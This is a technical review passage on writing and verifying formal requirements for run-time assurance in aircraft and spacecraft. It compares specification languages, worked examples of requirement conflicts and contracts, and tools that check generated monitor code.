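Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. Engineers sometimes leave out the optional fields. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which compares several case studies, describes a set of 42 requirements, 38 of which have no scope. Leaving out the timing is riskier. FRET offers ten timing options and, according to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), assumes "eventually" if the writer picks none. Deleting "within 4 ticks" from the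 example therefore produces the faulty formula above.

*Monitoring ROS2* (2022) explains that the condition in a FRETISH requirement triggers the obligation when it becomes true, or at the start of the scope if it is already true. Suppose the backup controller takes over, then hands back control while the gap is still below the threshold. The formula $\Box(c \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,4]}\, b)$ requires another takeover. The FRETISH sentence doesn't, because the condition has stayed true and so can't become true again. The 2025 version of the language added conditions that apply for as long as they hold.

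Structured English doesn't prevent boundary errors like the one in Have Leash's altitude rule. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, formalise the rule that an unmanned aircraft must stay "at least 250 ft horizontally or 50 ft vertically" from an intruder. Their FRETISH version requires more than 250 ft horizontally or more than 50 ft vertically. A monitor that rounds distances to whole feet could raise false alarms at exactly 250 ft.

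FRET helps writers catch such differences by displaying each requirement as an explanation in words, a diagram and formulas in both future-time and past-time logic. Its interactive simulator shows how changes in the signals affect whether the requirement is met. Dutle and colleagues build monitors from the past-time formulas.

FRET has since gained a field for probabilities, as *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) describes. Users can also arrange requirements as parents and children, but only for organisation. If an engineer files the takeover rule under "stay 30 metres from the leader", FRET doesn't check that following the rule is enough to keep that distance. That depends on the braking calculation, which somebody has to verify separately.

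SpeAR (Specification and Analysis of Requirements) is based on past-time LTL, so a writer would state the follower's rules in terms of what has happened so far, as in the "since" formula. Dutle and colleagues name SpeAR and FRETISH as input languages for a tool that prepares monitors.

RTLola describes calculations on streams of data instead of logical formulas. For example, Schirmer and colleagues define a stream that counts the samples at which an aircraft's altitude is above 600. For the follower, the engineer could define a counter that starts at 1 when the gap is below the threshold and the backup controller is not in command, rises by one at each sample, and returns to 0 when the backup controller takes over. If the counter reaches 5, the RTA system has broken the rule. RTLola can also average a measurement over a time window, which the four operators above can't do. RTLola suits people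 who are comfortable with programming.

Signal temporal logic is used to state requirements about measured quantities in continuous time. Sogokon and colleagues use it for a minimum-distance rule, which for the follower would be $\Box_{[0,\infty)}(d \geq 30)$. Besides a yes or no, it can give a robustness value, the margin by which a behaviour meets or misses the rule. If braking starts 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 seconds after the crossing, the worst-case robustness is 4.2, 0 or −4.2 metres respectively. Schirmer and colleagues report that Toyota uses such values to guide simulations towards failures. Here the value falls as the delay grows, so a search program can increase the delay until the rule is broken.

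| Language | Well suited to | Most accessible to |
|---|---|---|
| FRETISH (FRET) | Rules with a mode, a trigger and a deadline | Requirements engineers who know the defaults |
| SpeAR | Rules about what has happened so far | Engineers who know the past-time operators |
| RTLola | Counts, averages and other running calculations | Programmers |
| Signal temporal logic | Limits and deadlines for physical quantities, with a margin | Specialists in control or formal methods |

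Schirmer and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop monitoring languages, argue that these languages are easier to read and write than ordinary program code. They are comparing them with code rather than English, so the advantage is of little use to a pilot who can read neither C nor the monitoring language RTLola.

### The TCAS II precedent

Aviation had a large formal specification for collision avoidance long before these tools existed. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which is a warning system and not RTA, alerts airline pilots to nearby aircraft and recommends a climb or descent. Its official standard mixed English with pseudocode, an informal imitation of program code, and had been extensively revised six times since 1983.

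In 1990, a committee from government and industry started to write proper requirements in English. At the same time, Nancy Leveson's research group began a formal version as an experiment. Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues (1992) report in *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* that the committee adopted the formal version as the official specification and abandoned its English one.

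The researchers modelled the system as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. At first they wrote the conditions in predicate calculus, the standard notation of mathematical logic. The reviewers, who included pilots, airline representatives and manufacturers, told them to find a different notation. The researchers admitted that they too struggled with the longer expressions, and while looking for an alternative they found logical errors in their first attempt.

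They settled on AND/OR tables. Here is one for a follower whose pilot can also request a recovery:

| Condition | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap below the takeover threshold | T | · |
| Pilot has requested a recovery | · | T |
| Sensor data valid | T | · |

The backup controller takes over if every entry in at least one column matches. T means that the condition must be true, and a dot means that it doesn't matter. A reviewer should question whether the last dot is right, because it lets a pilot start an automatic recovery even when the sensor data are invalid. Leveson and colleagues found that making experts consider each dot revealed omissions. After a ten-minute introduction to the notation, the reviewers quickly found errors in the specification.

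TCAS II needed only three functions of time: the earlier value of a variable, whether a condition was true at an earlier point, and a timeout counted from when the system enters a state. A computer can evaluate all three from past data, which supports using past-time logic.

The group also separated goals from requirements. They argued that "minimise the number of near-misses" can't be a requirement because nobody can determine whether a system has achieved it. The same objection applies to the demand made 33 years later, in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, to "minimize false alarms".

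### Do engineers write and read these languages correctly?

Rozier's *Specification*, quoted earlier as calling specification arguably the biggest bottleneck, supports that judgement with figures for hours worked. Her team spent over 100 hours preparing the model-checking inputs for one design of an automated air traffic control system, and the checking took less than 10 hours of computing. A later study needed over 1,000 hours of preparation for 1,620 checks that averaged about five minutes each, or roughly 135 hours of checking. But the inputs include a model of the system as well as the formulas, so these figures don't show how much of the work was specification.

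Working hours also don't measure whether the formulas are right. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested 158 students over three years of a university logic course, and 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before. The participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether given sequences of states satisfied a formula. All three tasks produced errors, and the researchers made similar errors to the students. Translating English into LTL caused the most errors. A robotics talk prompted the study, after neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in his introduction to LTL.

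These participants weren't flight software engineers, and many of the students had attended only a few lectures on LTL. They also worked without a simulator like FRET's. Still, the researchers' errors suggest that experience alone doesn't prevent mistakes.

*STL* (2023) tested whether people, some of whom had no training in formal methods, could use temporal logic specifications to check that a system would behave safely. It concluded that such specifications are not inherently easy for humans to interpret, and that experts overestimate how easy they are. Azaiez and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that temporal logic may be popular because it is easier to explain to stakeholders, but they offer this only as an interpretation.

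Experience from projects is more encouraging. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports that FRETISH let specialists in formal methods and requirements engineers work together without a steep learning curve for either. The TCAS II reviewers learned to read AND/OR tables in ten minutes. But neither account measures how many errors people missed, and the TCAS II reviewers only had to read the tables, not write them. Leveson and colleagues deliberately made their language easier to read, even though this made it harder to write. The evidence therefore favours having specialists write the formulas, while pilots and engineers review them in a form designed for reading.

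Automatic checks can help the specialists. Rozier describes four:

- *Satisfiability*: can any behaviour at all satisfy the formula, and can any violate it?
- *Vacuity*: does the formula hold only because part of it never matters, for example because the trigger can't occur?
- *Realisability*: can the system satisfy the formula whatever its surroundings do?
- *Coverage*: do the formulas address all the behaviour of the system?

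If someone entered the takeover threshold in kilometres instead of metres, the gap might never fall below it, and a vacuity check could reveal this. A realisability check could find the conflict between the takeover rule and the nuisance rule if the engineers had included the switching delay. But $\Box(c \rightarrow \Diamond b)$, the takeover rule without its deadline, passes the first three checks because some behaviours satisfy it and others violate it, its trigger can occur, and a system can easily comply. Somebody who knows what the requirement was meant to achieve has to look at a sequence such as the five-second takeover and recognise that the formula should not accept it.

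## What does a full formal specification look like?

Two sensible requirements can conflict, as in the follower's rules, where one requires a takeover that another forbids. A full specification contains many such rules. It assigns each rule to a component and states what that component may assume about the other components, so that software can check whether the rules together keep the vehicle safe.

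Hobbs wrote a full formal specification for the conceptual spacecraft in her dissertation. The conference paper on the work, *Formal Specification And Analysis Of Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Run Time Assurance Requirements* (2021), describes the result as the first generalised RTA architecture for spacecraft to be both formally specified and analysed.

### Three additions to the switching design

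A spacecraft that inspects or docks with another has to fly close to it, so the RTA system can't just keep the two far apart. Hobbs added a fault monitor, an interlock monitor and a human-machine interface to the basic switching design.

The fault monitor checks the equipment that the RTA system relies on, because even a correctly designed escape manoeuvre can cause a collision if a sensor reports the wrong position.

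The interlock monitor checks whether an automatic manoeuvre is currently permitted. A manoeuvre can do harm even when all the equipment is working, for example if the thrusters fire while the two spacecraft are docked. Interlocks and faults need different responses, so a single "do not act" signal would not be enough. An interlock normally ends when the operation that requires it does, whereas a fault may last for the rest of the mission.

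The human-machine interface lets an operator start an escape or switch the protection off, and reports what the system is doing. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues list four concerns for this interface: how much risk the operator will accept, whether the operator can turn the system off, how transparent its behaviour is, and how it balances missed dangers against false alarms. A spacecraft's operator may be out of radio contact for much of each orbit, so an "off" command sent just before contact ends could leave the vehicle unprotected for longer than intended.

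### A small specification

A simplified example with the same components shows how the requirements fit together. Its numbers and formulas are illustrative and do not come from Hobbs's specification.

An inspector spacecraft examines a satellite, the target. It must stay at least 50 metres away and close at no more than 2 m/s. Like the spacecraft in the docking simulation by Dunlap and colleagues, it has a mass of 12 kilograms and a thrust of 1 newton, so it can brake at $1/12$ m/s². If we ignore the curvature of the orbit, the room left after full braking is

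$$h = d - 50 - 6v^2,$$

where $d$ is the distance in metres and $v$ the closing speed in metres per second. At 1 m/s the inspector needs 6 metres to stop closing. The monitor runs once a second and acts when $h$ falls below 6 metres, which at that speed means a distance of 62 metres.

The formulas use six signals. The collision monitor sets $k$ when there is danger, the fault monitor sets $f$ and the interlock monitor sets $i$. The operator sets $o$ to switch the protection off and $m$ to request an escape. The last signal, $b$, means the backup controller is in command.

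| Part of the system | Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | Stay at least 50 m from the target | $\Box(d \geq 50)$ |
| Whole vehicle | Close at no more than 2 m/s | $\Box(v \leq 2)$ |
| Collision monitor | Report danger when little margin in distance or speed is left | $\Box(h < 6 \lor v > 1.9 \rightarrow k)$ |
| Switch | Take over in danger unless something forbids it | $\Box(k \land \lnot f \land \lnot i \land \lnot o \rightarrow b)$ |
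| Switch | Do not start the escape manoeuvre during a fault | $\Box(f \rightarrow \lnot b)$ |
| Switch | Do not start it during an interlock | $\Box(i \rightarrow \lnot b)$ |
| Operator interface | Obey an "off" command | $\Box(o \rightarrow \lnot b)$ |
| Operator interface | Obey a request for an escape | $\Box(m \rightarrow b)$ |

The "off" command needs a time limit because radio contact has gaps. Let $q$ mark the arrival of an "off" command, and let $\blacklozenge_{[0,600]}\,q$ mean that $q$ held at some point in the last 600 samples, which span ten minutes. The rule $\Box(o \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[0,600]}\,q)$ then requires the protection to be restored after ten minutes unless the operator repeats the command.

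A spacecraft also needs a requirement about fuel. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues includes remaining fuel in the state of a spacecraft near a target, and counts running out as a safety violation. It measures fuel in newton-seconds, the thrust the fuel can still provide multiplied by time. Stopping a 12-kilogram inspection spacecraft from a speed of $v$ uses $12v$ newton-seconds, so while the spacecraft is approaching the target, its fuel $F$ must satisfy $\Box(F \geq 12v)$. Otherwise the monitor could switch to the backup controller at the right distance, but the spacecraft would have too little fuel to stop.

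### Templates, and the history of one requirement

Hobbs developed templates for her generalised architecture. Each template pairs a requirement containing blanks, such as "While [condition], the RTA system shall not command [manoeuvre]", with the matching formula $\Box(p \rightarrow \lnot b)$. On an F-16 the condition could be aerial refuelling, and on the inspector it could be that the two spacecraft are docked. The engineer fills in the blanks instead of constructing the logic again.

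Other projects have collected requirement patterns for wider use. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems Verifiable Requirements for Complex Systems* reports that the specification language SpeAR supports 30 patterns from Kansas State University, and that AFRL and Rockwell Collins added others called "while", "initial", "delta", "range" and "transition". Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025) are compiling a similar collection for space robots in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*.

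A template supplies the form of a requirement, but engineers still have to decide whether its content suits the new vehicle. The fault rule, for example, comes from the first priority of Auto GCAS, "do no harm", which led the developers to block the automatic recovery during faults.

Blocking the recovery on the F-16 leaves a pilot in command, but on the inspector $\Box(f \rightarrow \lnot b)$ leaves the unverified primary controller in command, possibly with false position data and now without protection. Shutting off the thrusters and coasting might be better, but an inspector 70 metres away and heading straight for the target at 1 m/s would hit it in 70 seconds. The specification would therefore also have to require the inspector to always follow a path that would miss the target if its thrusters stopped.

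### Contracts between components

Hobbs analysed her requirements with model checking and compositional reasoning. Compositional reasoning means proving properties of each component separately and then combining the results. Model checking a whole system at once can be impractical because the numbers of states in its components multiply. For five components with 100 states each, a tool has 500 states to examine if it checks them separately, but up to ten billion combinations if it checks them together.

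To combine the separate proofs, engineers write an assume-guarantee contract for each component. The contract states what the component may take for granted and what it promises in return. For the inspector, two contracts could read as follows:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and switch | The measured distance is within 1 m of the true one | The backup controller takes command while $h \geq 0$ |
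| Backup controller | It takes command while $h \geq 0$, and the thrusters deliver 1 N | The distance stays at or above 50 m |

A tool first checks each component against its own contract. For the monitor, this means showing that a 6-metre margin is enough. The sensor error uses up 1 metre, and $h$ can shrink by almost 4 metres in the second before the next check. The tool then compares the two contracts. The monitor's guarantee is exactly what the backup controller assumes, so the 50-metre limit follows from the two assumptions that remain, about the sensor and the thrusters. (This leaves aside faults, interlocks and the operator.)

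Suppose the sensor's supplier promises an accuracy of only 10 metres. This guarantee is weaker than the monitor's assumption, so the tool reports a mismatch without simulating any flight. This matters because a measured distance of 62 metres could be a true distance of 52, and braking from 1 m/s would then end at 46 metres.

Contracts can also be circular. If the monitor is guaranteed to work only when the switch works, and the switch only when the monitor works, both contracts could hold while neither component does anything useful. A sound method lets each component rely only on what the other did at earlier time steps, so the proof can start at the first step and work forward.

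Real vehicles have several layers of control, each relying on the one below. In work for AFRL, Barron Associates, the engineering firm that helped originate RTA, outlined contracts for these layers on unmanned aircraft. The attitude controller guarantees that the aircraft stays stable and follows the guidance system's commands. The guidance system assumes this and guarantees "spatial safety", which includes avoiding collisions. The outline lists both the assumptions and the guarantees for mission planning as "TBD". It is much easier to state what a stable attitude means than what a planner choosing between surveillance targets should guarantee.

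Barron Associates also used the contracts as the checks that the RTA monitor performs in flight. This is useful for assumptions that nobody can prove beforehand. For instance, the inspector's fault monitor could compare two independent distance sensors and report a fault if their readings differ by more than 2 metres, since two readings that are each within 1 metre of the true distance can't differ by more than that.

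Barron Associates chose the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment (AGREE) to analyse such contracts. AGREE is a tool from Rockwell Collins that handles true-or-false values, integers and real numbers. Engineers at Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, later used it on an RTA system for an aircraft that taxis under the control of a neural network. Cofer reports in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the aircraft stayed safe in the demonstration even when the network had defects. The contracts cover the parts around the network, so the analysis doesn't depend on how the network works.

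### Consistency, realisability and vacuity

A proof is of little use if the requirements are defective, so engineers also check the set of requirements before relying on what they prove from it.

A set of requirements is consistent if at least one behaviour satisfies all of them. It is realisable only if the system can satisfy them all whatever its surroundings do. The inspector's table is not realisable. The rules $\Box(m \rightarrow b)$ and $\Box(i \rightarrow \lnot b)$ are consistent, because the switch can obey both in a flight where the operator never requests an escape during an interlock. But the system can't prevent such a request, and when one occurs, the switch must break one of the rules.

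The usual remedy is an order of priority:

1. During a fault, the thrusters shut off.
2. During an interlock, the primary controller stays in command.
3. After an "off" command, the primary controller stays in command.
4. If the operator requests an escape, the backup controller takes over.
5. If the collision monitor reports danger, the backup controller takes over.
6. Otherwise, the primary controller stays in command.

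The switch applies the first line that fits. The five inputs ($f$, $i$, $o$, $m$ and $k$) have 32 combinations, and the list now gives exactly one response to each, so the switching rules are realisable. The backup controller takes over in only 3 of the 32. To write the list, the engineers must also decide whether an "off" command should still apply when the aircraft is in danger. The F-16's pilots insisted that it should, but they were on board and could see the ground.

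A requirement can also be logically realisable but physically impossible. "Stop within 10 metres from 2 m/s" contains no contradiction, but the inspector needs 24 metres to stop. A tool can detect the problem only if its model includes the inspector's mass and thrust.

Vacuity, where a requirement holds only because its trigger never occurs, is harder to notice because the tool reports success. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, for example, contains a slip that makes its set of resting points empty. These are points where a spacecraft can wait safely, ahead of or behind its target on the same orbit. As printed, the definition requires the position along the orbit, $x_2$, to be zero and also requires $|x_2| \geq R_{\min}$, where $R_{\min}$ is the minimum distance from the target. No state can satisfy both conditions. The sentence before the definition sets the correct variables to zero,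 so the intention is clear.

A tool could prove that every state in this set is safe, but only because the set is empty. A consistency check would find that the definition has no solution, so engineers should run such checks even when every proof has succeeded.

### Do the rules together keep the distance?

The most important question is whether the component rules imply the requirement on the whole vehicle, $\Box(d \geq 50)$. If a model checker finds a behaviour that satisfies every component rule but violates this requirement, it returns that behaviour step by step as a counterexample.

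Some counterexamples expose simple mistakes. In another example in the tutorial, the backup controller takes over if $h \geq \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. According to the text, the takeover should happen near the edge of the safe set, where $h$ is close to zero, so the inequality is the wrong way round. As written, it puts the backup controller in command deep inside the safe set and the primary controller in command at the edge. A model checker would return a state at the edge with the primary controller in command as a counterexample.

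The inspector's counterexample follows from the design and occurs even though every component obeys its rules. Suppose the inspector is 70 metres from the target and closing at 1 m/s when a 20-second interlock starts, and the primary controller holds that speed. When the interlock ends, the inspector is 50 metres away and still closing, so it will come within 44 metres even if it brakes fully at once.

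One way to repair the proof is to weaken the claim, so that the system guarantees 50 metres of separation only if no fault, interlock or "off" command has occurred. This claim is accurate and makes operators aware of the exceptions, but it does not limit their effect. Another way is to assume that the inspector never approaches the target during an interlock. The proof then works, but it relies on the unverified primary controller to keep the inspector from approaching.

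A third option is to let the interlock start only when the inspector isn't getting closer, and make it disable the thrusters for both controllers. The distance then can't shrink in the simplified model, where a spacecraft without thrust moves in a straight line at constant speed. This repair removes the counterexample without relying on the primary controller, but it stops the mission during every interlock.

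### The CubeSat study

Four years before the dissertation, Hobbs, publishing under the name Gross, had tried formal analysis on a smaller problem involving a 6U CubeSat, a satellite the size of six 10-centimetre cubes. Its attitude control system turns it with reaction wheels. When a wheel spins up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

*Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System* (Gross, 2016) formalised thirteen hypothetical requirements and used a different tool at each level of the design: SpeAR for the requirements, AGREE for the architecture, and Simulink Design Verifier for individual components of the satellite's simulation model. Gross chose a nonlinear system to stress the tools and find where they needed improvement.

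The companion paper, *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* (Gross, Clark and colleagues, 2016), reports the main proof, which shows that the outputs of the verified controller, of the decision module and of the whole RTA system never violate a set of safety properties describing the actuators' limits.

This is a narrower result than protection against collisions. A limit on a command restricts what the computer sends, not how the vehicle moves. As the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues explains, engineers can make any controller respect such a limit by clamping its output. For a limit of 1 in either direction, the clamped command is

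$$\sigma(u) = \max(-1, \min(1, u)).$$

A controller that always commanded full torque would satisfy this limit, yet it would spin the satellite faster until the wheels could accelerate it no further. By contrast, to prove that the inspector keeps its distance, a tool has to account for how each command changes the inspector's speed and position.

The CubeSat proof is still useful as part of a larger argument. In Barron Associates' scheme, collision avoidance assumes that the attitude controller below it works. An inspector with a single fixed thruster would have to turn before it could brake, so its escape would depend on the attitude controller.

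Gross also simulated the satellite's motion, using runs spread evenly over the range of conditions to examine violations of the limits on how fast the satellite turns and how far it overshoots its intended direction. She concluded that formal analysis should be combined with such simulations and with calculations of whether each requirement is physically feasible. Simulation can show that a requirement fails, but successful runs cannot prove that it always holds.

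### What lies outside the proof

The inspector's braking formula treats space as a straight line. In orbit, an object that has stopped relative to its target doesn't necessarily stay where it is. Let $x_1$ be the inspector's height above the target, $x_2$ its distance ahead along the orbit, and $n$ the angle in radians that the target travels each second. Solving the equations of motion in the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues for an inspector that starts at rest gives

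$$x_1(t) = (4 - 3\cos nt)\,x_1(0), \qquad x_2(t) = x_2(0) - 6(nt - \sin nt)\,x_1(0).$$

Suppose the backup controller stops the inspector 50 metres from the target, 5 metres above it and 49.7 metres ahead, in a 90-minute orbit. With its thrusters off, the inspector drifts back over the target and passes within about 30 metres of it half an hour later. The error was in the backup controller's contract, which guaranteed the distance by assuming straight-line motion; the braking manoeuvre and every logical step of the proof were correct. The interlock that disables the thrusters fails because of the same assumption.

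The tutorial offers two better places to wait. One is directly ahead of or behind the target, at the same height, where the inspector stays in place. The other is a closed path around the target, which the inspector follows without fuel if its upward speed is $\tfrac{n}{2}x_2$ and its forward speed is $-2nx_1$. This path is an ellipse twice as long as it is high, so an inspector that joins it from directly ahead must be at least 100 metres from the target to stay 50 metres away at the closest points, directly above and below. The whole takeover threshold would have to move outwards to allow for this.

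The contracts also assume that the sensors are accurate. If both distance sensors lose accuracy in the same way, for example because sunlight reflected from the target dazzles two identical cameras, their readings may still agree, and the fault monitor then reports nothing. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that measurements are within 1 metre of the true distance.

Another assumption is that all components take each step together, which makes the model simpler to analyse than a real vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues describe the proposed wingman's three layers of protection as working asynchronously. If the inspector's fault monitor ran half a second after its collision monitor, a takeover could rely on a fault report already half a second old. The engineers would have to model this delay or show that it makes no difference.

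Finally, the analysis covers a model of the software rather than the program on the flight computer. Gross recommends further work on less abstract models, estimates of rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and formal analysis of automatically generated code. Rounding can matter at a threshold, because a margin that is exactly zero in the model may be computed as slightly positive.

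## How is the working monitor shown to meet its specification?

Errors can enter at every step of turning a consistent set of requirements into software that runs on an aircraft, and engineers need different evidence for each kind of error. For example, the inspector spacecraft's monitor checks the distance once a second, but the spacecraft also moves between checks. A programmer can mistranslate a correct formula, and a tool that generates the code can introduce other errors.

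| Gap | Evidence that helps to close it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle moves continuously, but the monitor checks it at intervals | A proof about a model that includes both |
| A programmer could translate a formula into code wrongly | A tool that generates the code from the formula |
| The tool could contain errors | A proof that each generated program matches its specification |
| The requirement or the model could be wrong | Simulation and flight tests |

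### Proof between the checks

A hybrid program models continuous movement together with discrete decisions. Differential equations describe the movement, such as a gap that shrinks at the closing speed. The decisions resemble steps in ordinary software, such as setting a variable, testing a condition, choosing a branch or repeating a step. In a hybrid program for the follower, the primary controller flies the aircraft for up to a tenth of a second, the monitor tests the gap, and then one of the two controllers continues the flight. A proof covers every possible run of the program, including the moments between tests.

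*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, NASA, 2024) presents a way to verify run-time assurance for drones. Its tool, Plaidypvs, adds hybrid programs to the theorem prover PVS. A person guides the proof, and PVS checks each step.

They proved one general rule for switching designs, which engineers can reuse. Let $S$ be the safety property, such as a minimum distance. The engineers choose a condition $G$ that describes states from which the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe. They then have to prove three things:

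1. At the start, $S$ holds, and either the monitor's check passes or $G$ holds.
2. While the primary controller flies, with at most $\tau$ seconds between checks, $S$ continues to hold, and $G$ holds whenever the check would fail.
3. If the backup controller takes over in a state where $G$ holds, it preserves $S$ for as long as it flies.

The proof assumes nothing about the primary controller except a bound on what it can do, such as a top speed. The airframe may guarantee that bound even when a neural network chooses the commands.

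The time between checks enters the proof as $\tau$, so the result includes a requirement on the sensors. In one example, a delivery drone meets another aircraft head-on between tall buildings. The two must stay more than $D$ metres apart, measured either along the street or across it. The backup controller moves the drone sideways with acceleration $A$, which takes $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds to cover $D$ metres. Meanwhile, the aircraft may approach each other at twice their top speed, $V_{\max}$. The primary controller may therefore stay in command only while the distance along the street is greater than

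$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right).$$

Suppose $D$ is 25 metres, $A$ is 2 m/s² and the top speed is 15 m/s. The threshold is then $175 + 30\tau$ metres, so each extra second between checks adds 30 metres to it. If the drone's sensor can detect other aircraft only within 200 metres, the monitor has to check at least once every 0.83 seconds. The proof also requires $\tau$ to be less than $\sqrt{2D/A}$, which is 5 seconds here, so the sensor's range sets the stricter limit.

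Faster checks don't always help much. In another example, a fixed-wing drone must stay inside a circular airspace, and the backup controller turns it back towards the centre. The band in which the backup controller flies the drone must be at least as wide as the distance covered between checks plus the diameter of the turn. For a drone that flies at up to 28 m/s, turns at 0.2 radians per second and checks its position every half-second, that comes to 14 metres plus 280 metres, so even a perfect sensor would narrow the band by only 14 metres.

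Slagel and colleagues report that a limit on $\tau$ also emerged while proving an example with a leader and a follower. But the takeover threshold printed for that example can't be right, because it falls as the time between checks grows, when it should rise. An engineer who copied the printed formula into a monitor would get an unsafe threshold. The proof files are separate from the paper and may contain a correct version.

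### From a sentence to flight code

NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project set out to remove such copying. ICAROUS is open-source software for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. It detects conflicts with obstacles and other aircraft and computes manoeuvres to resolve them. Dutle and colleagues trace the rule about staying 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from an intruder through the planned chain:

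1. An engineer enters the rule in FRET, which produces a past-time formula.
2. A prototype translator called Ogma turns the formula into a monitor written in Copilot, a monitoring language developed by NASA researchers and others.
3. Copilot generates C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and takes a predictable time to run.
4. Ogma generates a second program, which collects the aircraft's data for the monitor and handles any violations it reports.

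People still have to link each name in a FRET requirement to the right measurement in ICAROUS. The name "horizontal_intruder_distance", for example, is an arbitrary label, and if it were linked to a measurement in metres, the monitor would require 250 metres instead of 250 feet. Adding a rule also requires new code, whereas operators normally change only the settings of ICAROUS between flights. Dutle and colleagues suggest installing common monitors in advance, with limits that operators can adjust.

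The project was still under way in 2020, and the overview reports neither flight results nor running times. The project's monitors only warn an operator, who must then return the aircraft to a safe state.

Copilot monitors have since flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, according to Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying the monitors, the team supplied a proof that the C code matched the Copilot specification. The evidence that the monitors didn't crash and stayed within their time and memory limits came from random tests and memory measurements.

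### Checking each generated program

The proof came from CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks every program Copilot generates. Scott and colleagues built it in just under a year, whereas proving the whole code generator correct would have been a much larger task.

The follower's takeover rule shows what the tool has to prove. The rule refers to the last four samples, which the C program would keep in a short array, overwriting the oldest value each time. CopilotVerifier would have to establish that:

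- the array starts with the values that the specification prescribes;
- if the array matches the specification at one step, it still matches at the next, whatever the sensors report;
- the program raises an alarm exactly when the specification requires one.

If a match holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds throughout a flight of any length. The tool also checks that the program never reads outside the array.

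CopilotVerifier found several errors when its developers ran it on Copilot's own test examples. One error was in the sign function, where the C code returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. A monitor that used this function to tell whether the follower was closing would have given the wrong answer for a follower that was keeping its distance. The Copilot team has fixed the errors.

CopilotVerifier also checked a monitor for "well clear", the separation that a drone must keep from other traffic. The monitor predicts how close two aircraft will come and compares the result with limits on distance and time. CopilotVerifier took less than a second to prove that the C code raises its alarm exactly when the specification does. It showed that the code and the specification apply the same decimal arithmetic operations in the same order, without modelling what those operations compute. The proof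 therefore doesn't show that the results are accurate, and a rounding error near a limit could affect the code and the specification equally.

The proof doesn't cover some other assumptions. The tool examines code compiled without optimisation, but the version that flies may be optimised, so engineers have to trust the compiler. They also have to ensure that the program responding to an alarm doesn't overwrite the monitor's memory. Copilot treats time as a series of steps whose length depends on the application. If the delivery drone's monitor has to run every 0.83 seconds, the engineers need separate evidence that the flight computer will run it that often.

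### Making the code traceable

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has used the monitoring language RTLola on its ARTIS family of unmanned aircraft. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The framework analyses the monitor's resource use before the flight and guarantees that the monitor won't interfere with the aircraft's normal operation. Earlier work on the same aircraft, *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), reports faster debugging and flight-log analysis, and better records of what each component assumed about the others. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) adds an electric aircraft made by Volocopter to the major case studies.

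Certification reviewers want to follow each requirement into the code that implements it. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues at DLR and Volocopter, describes how RTLola could support this. Their monitor checks the positions that other aircraft broadcast, because a drone may manoeuvre automatically only on positions that a second sensor has confirmed. The engineer puts each requirement's number beside its RTLola version, and the compiler copies the number into the generated code. The compiler also adds comments that explain what each part of the code calculates, how much memory it needs and where it gets its data.

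The published example shows why reviewers need to read the code as well as trace it. One requirement says that beyond 14 nautical miles, the error in the other aircraft's bearing must not exceed 0.8 degrees. The printed RTLola rule instead holds when the error is greater than 0.8 degrees. Since the monitor raises an alarm when the rule doesn't hold, it would reject good data and accept bad data.

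The code printed for the bearing error also differs from its specification. For a distance of $r$ metres, the specified formula is $\arctan\left(370.4/(r - 370.4)\right)$, but the code omits the brackets and calculates $370.4/r - \arctan(370.4)$. At 14 nautical miles, the code gives about −1.55 radians instead of 0.014. Both errors may have arisen while Torens and colleagues prepared the example for publication. However, they argue that automatic compilation ensures that code meets its specification, and that claim needs a check like CopilotVerifier's. They point to existing research on verified compilation for this purpose.

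### What formal tools save

Certification still relies heavily on reviews and tests, so companies also want to know whether formal tools make this work cheaper. Herencia-Zapana, Lopez and colleagues measured the difference in *Formal Verification Tool Evaluation For Unmanned Aircraft Containing Complex Functions*, using an RTA system that GE Aviation was building around an open-source autopilot. An engineer who knew the conventional requirements database well but knew little about formal methods took seven requirements for a geofence monitor through both the conventional and the formal process.

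Writing, reviewing and correcting the requirements took 5 hours with the conventional process and 18 with the formal tool. The engineer then needed 20 hours to write 30 tests by hand, whereas the formal tool generated 30 in less than a minute. In total, the conventional process took 25 hours and the formal one 19, which is 24 per cent less. Using the test generator required prior knowledge of the tool, so a company new to it would also have to pay for training.

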